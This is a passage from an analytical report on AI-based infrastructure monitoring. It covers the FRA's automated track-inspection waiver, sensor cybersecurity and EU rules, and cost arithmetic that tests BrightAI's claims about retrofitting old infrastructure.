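In January 2021 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let BNSF continue with fewer visual inspections, but it then refused to extend this to more routes. In June 2024 the appeals court ruled that the refusal was arbitrary. The agency had demanded proof that the change would improve safety, while the law requires only that it be "consistent with railroad safety". Meanwhile, a committee of railways, unions and officials had met 11 times without agreeing. In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (2024)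 still wrote that measuring track geometry was no substitute for visual inspection.

In April 2025, the railways asked for an industry-wide waiver. Several senators supported the technology in a letter but warned against becoming "overly reliant" on it (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December 2025.

| Condition | What the railways asked for | What the FRA allowed |
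|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | twice a month | once a week |
| Automated measurements | at least monthly | at least monthly |
| Geometry defects per 100 miles | up to 4.0 | up to 2.0 |
| Serious geometry defects per 100 miles | up to 0.2 | up to 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours from the measurement | 24 hours from notification |
| Time to act on a serious defect | 48 hours from the measurement | immediately on notification |
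| Normal inspections resume | after two months over a limit | the week after exceeding a limit |

A defect is "serious" here if trains would have to slow down by two or more speed classes to run legally. Acting on a defect can mean lowering the speed limit until a crew repairs the track. The FRA's deadlines are less strict than they look because they count only from when a qualified employee has checked the data, though the railway must do this promptly.

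The FRA also prohibits railways from cheating by lowering the speed limit just before a measurement, so that fewer defects count, and raising it afterwards without doing repairs. Railways must report every derailment on the tracks concerned within 24 hours and send in monthly data, which the agency publishes. The waiver lasts five years, and the FRA will decide after the first year whether to allow even fewer visual inspections.

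### Where the railway case stands now

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on part of its network on 5 April. CSX was to follow on 1 July on about 3,000 miles of route, including most of its lines along Interstate 95 on the East Coast, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), by the union BMWED. Norfolk Southern started in August, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*. BMWED estimated that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the large railways' track from July.

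It is too early to judge the results. In Union Pacific's first month, the equipment found about 90 defects on 2,198 miles of track. The railway would have had to measure every mile at least twice that month to keep its average under the limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles measured. The union also complains that neither Union Pacific nor BNSF submitted the full measurements, so outsiders can't check whether the equipment missed defects that inspectors found later.

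Norfolk Southern has had four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after its waiver began. The railway had not reduced visual inspections there and was using the equipment only to supplement them, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), so the derailments are not evidence against the waiver. The union supports the Secure Tracks Act, a bill in Congress that would write the twice-weekly inspections into law.

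### What carries over to poles and pipes

The railways needed more than seven years to get from the first pilot to a national waiver, and the regulator then only halved the required inspection visits. That saves a busy line 52 visits a year. A California utility that has to dig around a pole once in 10 or 20 years would gain much less from a similar waiver.

Railways also had an easier case to prove. The law sets how far apart the rails may be, and the equipment measures that distance directly. For wooden poles, General Order 95 sets a minimum strength, but a sticker measures things like heat, sound or vibration. BrightAI would first have to show how these readings relate to strength, for example by monitoring old poles and then breaking them in a test yard. Pipes are closer to the railway case, because a device inside the pipe can measure wall thickness, which engineers already use to calculate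 the safe pressure.

Costs differ as well. One train can measure hundreds of miles in a day, but a utility needs a sticker for every pole.

Regulators could still copy the design of the FRA's waiver. An operator could visit less often as long as its defect rate stayed below a limit, and would have to resume normal visits if the rate exceeded it. Weekly railway inspections also continue to find what the equipment misses, and the random checks suggested earlier could do the same for poles.

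### What an attacker could do with a sensor

A read-only sensor sends measurements but can't operate anything. An attacker who took over such sensors on a power line could not cut anyone's power, but could send out crews for nothing or make a damaged pole look healthy. The fake healthy reading would be more dangerous, especially if the utility had stopped inspecting the pole. However, if an alert automatically opened a switch, as in PG&E's system for fallen wires, a false alert could black out a neighbourhood.

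The connection to the control room is a bigger risk than the sensor. Utilities use SCADA software to monitor and operate valves and switches remotely, and "historian" databases to store past readings. BrightAI says Stateful can work with both and that the company reviews the connections with each customer. Its description doesn't make clear whether Stateful only reads from SCADA or can also send commands. A cautious utility could prevent commands by sending Stateful a copy of the data over a link whose hardware carries data only one way.

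BrightAI describes its security as "Enterprise-grade by design" and mentions edge processing, data security and privacy, but it names no security standard, certificate or outside audit in that description. Edge processing improves security by keeping most readings off the network. However, it also puts the AI model and the sensor's digital keys on a pole, where anyone with a ladder can take them. The thief can then impersonate that pole, or every pole if the sensors share a key.

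In April 2024 a hacking group called Blackjack, which has been linked to Ukraine, said it had disabled 87,000 sensors belonging to Moskollektor, a company that runs underground utility tunnels in Moscow. The security company Claroty analysed the malicious software and concluded that the group had probably left the sensors intact but destroyed about 500 gateways, the small computers that collect the sensors' readings. Moskollektor would still have lost the readings until somebody replaced the gateways.

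BrightAI's customers have more than 50,000 sites. If a malicious update disabled one gateway at each site, replacing them at a rate of four per crew per day would take more than 12,500 crew days. Customers could limit this risk by testing updates at a few sites first.

Attacks on control systems can do more immediate harm. In December 2015, hackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened switches remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged communication devices at substations, so engineers had to drive there to restore power by hand. A utility that had replaced most of its field crews with sensors would find it harder to restore power this way.

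### Which security rules apply

In the United States, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid, known as NERC CIP, cover mainly power stations and transmission lines of 100 kilovolts and above. They apply most directly to devices whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That probably includes a sensor that can trip a line, but not a sticker that only reports a tower's condition. Most wooden poles carry lower-voltage distribution lines, which are largely outside these standards, so their security requirements depend on state rules and the utility's own contracts.

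European rules go further. The NIS2 directive makes electricity, gas, heating and water suppliers responsible for risks from their own suppliers, so these utilities will probably ask BrightAI for much more detail than its website gives. Utilities must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to makers of connected devices. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, and manufacturers will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. Those updates are a problem for a sticker with a five-year battery, because receiving and installing them uses energy.

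### When the EU AI Act treats monitoring as high-risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. An explanatory note in the Act gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, so a monitoring tool can be a safety component even if it doesn't control any equipment.

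Some of BrightAI's products would probably count as high-risk under the Act, and others wouldn't. A sensor that a gas supplier uses instead of inspections to detect dangerous faults very likely counts. An assistant that writes up finished repairs probably doesn't. Software that sorts drone pictures is harder to classify. If an engineer still looks at every picture, a sorting mistake may do little harm, but if the software discards pictures it classifies as harmless, the engineer could miss a dangerous crack. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, though the maker has to document why the exemption applies.

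These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

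AI systems already on the European market by December 2027 can benefit from a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. This gives BrightAI a reason to start selling in Europe before then, but it may not stay exempt for long if it keeps improving its models. Once the rules apply to a product, its maker must manage its risks, allow for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. European customers would then receive accuracy figures, which BrightAI has not published.

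## Can old infrastructure be retrofitted instead of rebuilt?

Hawkinson told Lichtenberg that the world can retrofit its infrastructure and doesn't have to rebuild all of it. Taken literally, this is true, since one water main that can safely stay in the ground for another ten years is enough to prove it. Investors may well hear a bigger claim, that operators who monitor their old assets can largely avoid replacing them. Hawkinson comes close to saying this in the commentary that QOSHE reposted, where he calls "the deterioration of the physical systems that keep society running" the big problem and proposes physical AI to "prevent and reverse it". A sensor can't reverse rust or rot, but at best it can show a crew where to make a repair.

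A utility budgeting for new pipes and power lines can postpone some purchases if only the literal claim is true, but it can cancel most of them if the bigger claim is true.

### The argument and its premises

Hawkinson has not set out an argument for the bigger claim, but it would have to go roughly like this:

1. Many failures come from deterioration that nobody has noticed.
2. Deterioration gives a warning that somebody can detect.
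3. Operators can add sensors to old assets cheaply.
4. Operators act on the warning in time.
5. The extra years of service are worth more than the monitoring costs.
6. Therefore, operators can largely monitor old assets instead of replacing them.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all five premises are true, because they are all about wear. Operators also replace assets that are in good condition but too small, dangerous by design or no longer legal. The argument therefore also needs the premise that wear is the main reason for replacement. The premises also have to be true of the same assets. If each held for 80% of assets, independently of the others, all five would hold for about a third.

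*Energy* (2025), a chapter of the American Society of Civil Engineers' infrastructure report card, attributes 80% of power outages since 2000 to weather. It also reports that 70% of American transmission lines and power transformers are at least 25 years old. The equipment's age is a reason to suspect unnoticed deterioration, but a falling tree can break a new wire as well as an old one, and a sensor on the pole would have had no fault to detect beforehand.

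However, poles often fall because of both weather and decay. In the hurricane comparison described earlier, the utility with the less accurate inspections replaced 18 times as many poles as its neighbour. Unnoticed deterioration probably causes many failures, including some recorded as weather damage. Even so, a utility that knew the exact condition of every pole would still have many outages.

Sensors detect some kinds of deterioration much more easily than others. A worn bearing heats up, and PG&E's smart meters detected transformers that were beginning to fail. But a sensor would probably have missed the worn hook that caused the Camp Fire, and it may miss underground rot. A drone or an inspector with a shovel can find such faults, so the operator can still keep the old asset, but only if it continues the scheduled inspections that BrightAI wants to replace.

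Sensors look very cheap next to new pipe. The American Water Works Association's *Beyond the Replacement Era* (2026), a study of what American drinking water systems will need by 2050, puts the cost of a new water main at $500 to $600 a foot, or $2.6 million to $3.2 million a mile. Monitoring a mile of main with a sensor every 200 metres would cost about $1,600 a year, assuming $200 a year per sensor as in earlier examples.

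That comparison is less favourable for cheap assets. PG&E's average cost for clearing a maintenance tag was about $12,000. At 5% interest, putting off a $12,000 job saves $600 a year, and a sensor costing $200 a year would use up a third of that, not counting the cost of false alarms. Large networks are also expensive to cover. The US has about 2.2 million miles of water pipe, so sensors every 200 metres would cost around $3.5 billion a year. An operator can avoid most of this expense by monitoring only the assets that are expensive to replace or already in poor condition.

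Monitoring helps most when the warning comes years ahead, because even a slow organisation can then respond. Xcel had 17 days between Osmose's notice and the Smokehouse Creek Fire, but its rules allowed a year to act. With transformers, the utility may not control the delay. ASCE reports that buyers waited an average of 120 weeks for a new one in June 2024, up from 50 weeks in 2021. If a sensor gives three months' warning, a utility without a spare can reduce the load on the old transformer and hope it lasts, but it can't replace it in time. Still, the long wait makes an early warning more valuable.

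### The value of a five-year delay

The last premise, that extra years of service are worth more than monitoring costs, can be checked with a little arithmetic. Suppose an operator puts off a $1 million replacement for five years, the price stays the same, and money earns 5% a year. The saving in present value is

$1,000,000 × (1 - 1/1.05⁵) ≈ $216,000

because $784,000 in the bank today will grow to $1 million by the time the bill arrives. Put differently, the operator keeps $50,000 in interest at the end of each year. The delay makes sense if monitoring and extra failures together cost less than that.

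Suppose a failure costs $1 million more than a planned replacement, and a new asset would not fail during the five years. Sensors cost $2,000 a year and catch 70% of failures in time. Replacing the asset now costs $50,000 a year. Waiting has the following yearly costs, not counting false alarms and ordinary repairs.

| Yearly chance of failure without sensors | Waiting without sensors | Waiting with sensors | Cheapest choice |
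|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $8,000 | wait, with sensors |
| 10% | $100,000 | $32,000 | wait, with sensors |
| 30% | $300,000 | $92,000 | replace now |

The sensors change the decision only if the chance of failure is between 5% and 16% a year. Below 5%, the operator should delay replacement even without sensors, and above 16% it should replace the asset anyway. Raising the detection rate to 90% would move the upper limit from 16% to 48%. Without knowing BrightAI's detection rate, a customer can't tell which of its assets fall within the range.

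The table also shows how a supplier could easily take too much credit. At a 2% risk, an operator with sensors saves $42,000 a year by waiting, but it would have saved $30,000 without them, so the sensors contribute only $12,000. At a 10% risk, the whole saving depends on the sensors, but it is $18,000 a year, or about $78,000 in present value over the five years, much less than $216,000.

Rising prices make waiting less attractive. If the replacement's price rises by 3% a year, the saving from a five-year delay falls to about $92,000, before counting the cost of monitoring or failures. Some prices have risen much faster. Transformer prices have increased by 60% to 80% since January 2020, according to ASCE. If the price of a $1 million asset rose by 60% over the next five years, an operator that waited would lose about $254,000 in present value.

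American regulators generally let investor-owned utilities earn a return on the equipment they buy, but only recover what they spend on operations. A subscription to a monitoring service usually counts as an operating cost. Delaying replacement can therefore save customers money but reduce the utility's profit, so the utility may prefer to build. Most water systems are publicly owned and have no shareholders, so they would have more reason to monitor, though they have less money to start with.

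### Four assets that test the argument

Many older American houses get their water through a lead service line, the small pipe between the house and the main. Even if the line never leaks, lead dissolves into the water and can harm children's brains. Monitoring the pipe's condition doesn't prevent this, because a lead pipe is harmful even when new.

Utilities can add chemicals that coat the inside of lead pipes and reduce the lead in the water, which is a kind of retrofit, but they still have to replace the pipes. As of March 2026, federal rules required them to remove all lead lines by 2037. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in November 2025 that 4.0 million lines needed replacing, while ASCE's *Drinking Water* (2025), published earlier that year, gave more than 9 million. A March 2026 study by the American Water Works Association uses a cost of $12,500 per line in 2022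 prices, for a total of about $55 billion in today's money. AI could reduce the cost a little, for instance by predicting from old records which houses have lead lines, so that crews dig fewer test holes.

A condition sensor would not help with a power line that is in perfect condition but too small for new demand. ASCE expects American data centres to need 35 gigawatts by 2030, up from 17 in 2022. In Nevada, the growth has pushed the power industry to build new plants and upgrade its transmission network (ASCE, 2026).

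Sensors can let some existing power lines carry more current. A line's limit depends mainly on how hot the wire gets, because hot metal expands and the wire sags towards the ground. Operators often set the limit by assuming a hot day with little wind. The heat produced grows with the square of the current, so if wind doubles the cooling, the line can safely carry about 41% more current. A sensor that measures the wire's temperature or sag lets the operator use this extra capacity.

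This is a case of retrofitting instead of building, but it has limits. A data centre draws power around the clock, including on still, hot afternoons when the line has no spare capacity. BrightAI's home page also advertises finding defects, which is different from finding spare capacity.

In a fire zone, a branch that touches two bare wires on a power line can create an arc and drop burning material into the grass. Insulating the wires prevents many such arcs, and burying them puts them out of reach of trees and wind. Monitoring can reveal some faults early or cut the power faster, but it does not remove the danger.

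How much a utility should do to prevent fires depends on how much fire damage it expects. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that insulation costs $1 million a mile and prevents 65% of the damage, while burial costs $3 million a mile and prevents 98%. Sensors at PG&E's Gridscope spacing, about 13 a mile, cost $2,600 per mile each year and prevent 25%, roughly half the reduction reported in the study Gridware funded. The yearly costs per mile below count construction as 5% annual interest and include the remaining fire damage.

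| Choice | Expected damage $50,000 a year | $200,000 a year | $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wires bare | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitor | $40,100 | $152,600 | $377,600 |
| Insulate | $67,500 | $120,000 | $225,000 |
| Insulate and monitor | $65,700 | $105,100 | $183,900 |
| Bury | $151,000 | $154,000 | $160,000 |

Expected damage of $200,000 a year equals a one in 5,000 chance each year that this mile starts a $1 billion fire. On these assumptions, monitoring alone is the best choice only for the safest of the three lines. For the most dangerous line, a utility that installed sensors instead of burying it would lose more than $200,000 a year per mile.

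Burial takes years of planning and digging, though, and the sensors would save about $122,000 a year on that line in the meantime. Many lines will never be buried. The country has more than 5.5 million miles of local power lines, and at $3 million a mile, burying them all would cost about $16.5 trillion, though some are already underground. Utilities spent $11.8 billion on underground lines in 2023, according to ASCE. Hawkinson's literal claim is most convincing here, because nobody is going to rebuild all of these lines.

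The best case for retrofitting is a sound water main that has reached its planned age. The American Water Works Association estimates the need for new mains by assuming that a pipe lasts 100 years, so utilities should replace 1% of their mains a year. That rule is sensible for a national estimate but doesn't work well for choosing which pipes to replace, because soil, pressure and the quality of the original work also affect how long a pipe lasts.

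A main breaks somewhere in the United States about every two minutes, according to ASCE figures that the association cites. Across 2.2 million miles of mains, that averages one break per mile about every eight years. Replacing a mile of main costs at least $132,000 a year in interest. Preventing breaks would therefore justify replacing an average mile only if each break did more than about $1.1 million in damage. Some breaks do that much, such as those under a hospital or a busy junction, but most do far less. For a mile that breaks every year, the threshold is only $132,000.

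The utility therefore needs to know which miles are bad. It can learn a lot from its own repair records, which are free. Acoustic sensors would add early warning of leaks, and a robot that measured wall thickness could show whether a pipe that had never broken was about to start breaking. If the pipe was sound, a second measurement ten years later might be enough, without a permanent sensor.

American water utilities are already putting off most of this work. They spend about $33.6 billion a year on capital projects of every kind. Even if they spent all of it on mains at the lower price, replacing the network once would take more than 170 years. In effect, they have chosen to keep old pipes in service, mostly without monitoring them. For such a utility, the alternative to sensors is leaving old pipes unchecked, and the case for BrightAI's product is much stronger against that alternative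 than against rebuilding.

### How much of the spending is for worn-out equipment

Estimates of infrastructure needs are often so large that almost any saving sounds worthwhile. ASCE (2025) estimates that the United States needs to invest $9.1 trillion between 2024 and 2033 to bring 18 kinds of infrastructure into good repair. It expects $5.4 trillion to be available, which leaves a gap of $3.7 trillion. Energy, drinking water, wastewater and stormwater, the categories closest to BrightAI's main business, account for about $3.5 trillion of the $9.1 trillion. Much of the rest is for roads, schools, bridges and public transport. ASCE's members design and build infrastructure, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

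A footnote defines all of these needs as "deferred maintenance", which would mean that nearly all of them come from wear. That is hard to reconcile with ASCE's *Failure to Act* (2021), which based its estimate of energy needs on demand for electricity, the changing mix of energy sources and government policy, as well as the age of the equipment. If the newer estimate used a similar method, a good part of its $1.9 trillion for energy is for power plants and lines that don't exist yet, so they can't be retrofitted.

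Estimates of drinking water infrastructure needs differ by a factor of about three. The EPA's seventh survey, published in 2023, found a need of $625 billion over 20 years, or about $31 billion a year. That was 14% more than in the previous survey after adjusting for inflation, according to *EPA Sends 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Report to Congress* (2023), a notice from ASDWA, the association of state drinking water officials. The seventh survey was still the latest in September 2026, when the EPA described the eighth as a future project. ASCE's estimate comes to $67 billion a year, and the American Water Works Association's to about $90 billion.

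The EPA's figure is low partly because utilities could report only projects that were already planned and eligible for a federal loan programme. The American Water Works Association therefore started from that figure, extended it to 25 years and added the missing costs. The association represents water utilities, which would like more federal money, but its study is useful because it separates the reasons for spending.

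| Reason for spending, 2026–2050 | Capital cost in billions of 2025 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing and repairing existing assets | 960 | 40–46% |
| New mains and treatment capacity for growth | 768–797 | 33–37% |
| Protection against drought, floods and other hazards | 264–561 | 13–23% |
| New rules on lead and PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) | 94–106 | 4–5% |

By this count, wear accounts for less than half of the $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion in the main estimate. Sensors can't meet the other needs, such as supplying a new suburb or filtering chemicals out of a river. Wear's share could be higher, because the association's separate estimate for mains alone, based on the 1% rule, is $1.45 trillion to $1.74 trillion.

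Monitoring could still reduce the share that comes from wear. If it let utilities keep mains for an average of 110 years instead of 100, they would replace 20,000 miles a year instead of 22,000 under the association's rule, saving $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion. Monitoring every main would offset $3.5 billion of that saving. Monitoring only the oldest quarter of the network would cost about $0.9 billion and probably preserve most of the saving. In either case, the net saving would cover only a small part of the funding shortfall, which the association puts at $56.6 billion a year.

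The $1.4 trillion that Stanciuc says American utilities plan to spend on the grid by 2030 also includes power plants, according to the press release *Utilities are Planning to Spend $1.4 Trillion on Capital Expenditures Through 2030* (PowerLines, 2026). PowerLines, a nonprofit, based the figure on the earnings calls of 51 investor-owned utilities. Utilities gave a breakdown for about $1 trillion of the spending. Around 49% of that was for transmission and distribution and nearly 30% for generation, according to the industry site Energy Central.

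The planned total was $1.1 trillion a year earlier, and Fortune (2026) names data centres as the leading cause of the growth. Tamborrino (2026) lists data centres, extreme weather and ageing equipment as the main reasons for the spending. None of these sources gives a separate share for ageing equipment, but older figures allow a rough upper limit. According to ASCE, investor-owned utilities put 34% of their transmission investment and 37% of their distribution investment into adaptation, hardening and resilience in 2022. That left about 64% of grid investment for everything else, including growth and wear.

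If the same shares apply to the plans for 2030, growth and wear on the grid together account for at most 31% of the $1.4 trillion, or about $440 billion. If half of this is for wear, which is a guess, and sensors let utilities delay all of that spending for five years at no extra risk, they would save about $48 billion in present value, or 3% of the planned spending. Wear's share may be larger, since hardening a line often means replacing an old pole with a stronger one, and power plants wear out too. But even if the saving were three times as large, utilities would still have to carry out most of their plans. The premise that operators replace assets mainly because of wear is probably false for the power grid and at best half true for drinking water.

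### The estimate of $7 trillion in waste

BrightAI estimates that the way the world runs its infrastructure wastes more than $7 trillion a year. The company does not appear to have published how it calculated this number or what it counts as waste.

BrightAI's $7 trillion waste figure is almost 6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. By common estimates, the world invests about $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year in infrastructure, depending on the definition, so the waste would be around twice the investment. That could be true, because an outage costs a factory far more than it costs the utility, and the factory's loss doesn't appear in any infrastructure budget. But most of the $7 trillion then can't be money that operators spend on building.

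The $7 trillion can hardly be money that operators spend on needless inspections either. BrightAI ties 50% to 80% of operating costs to labour and truck rolls. Even if all of that were waste, operators would need total running costs of $8.75 trillion to $14 trillion a year, or 7% to 12% of world output, for the waste to reach $7 trillion.

The American losses that BrightAI listed in July 2025 suggest a worldwide total far below $7 trillion. BrightAI put outages at $150 billion a year and industrial downtime at $50 billion. Lost water adds $6.4 billion, according to a Bluefield Research estimate cited by the American Water Works Association, which brings the American total to about $206 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries lose money at the same rate, the worldwide total is around $0.8 trillion. Countries with less reliable grids surely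 lose more in proportion to their output, but the rate outside the United States would have to be more than ten times the American one to reach $7 trillion.

The reverse calculation is equally odd, since a quarter of $7 trillion is $1.75 trillion a year, nearly twice the $0.9 trillion a year that ASCE thinks the United States needs to invest in all 18 categories. BrightAI may be counting much more than it listed in 2025, perhaps air conditioning, food contamination and other fields where it has customers. Until it publishes the calculation, the number is best treated as a marketing claim.

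Sensors could recover only part of the smaller total. Weather causes 80% of outages, and if it also accounts for 80% of their $150 billion cost, about $30 billion has other causes. Adding downtime and leaks brings the total to about $86 billion a year in the United States and perhaps $350 billion worldwide, or 5% of BrightAI's figure. Monitoring would prevent some of those losses, and suppliers would collect part of the savings. The market would still be very large for a company whose revenue was around $37 million a year in early 2025, about one ten-thousandth of $350 billion.
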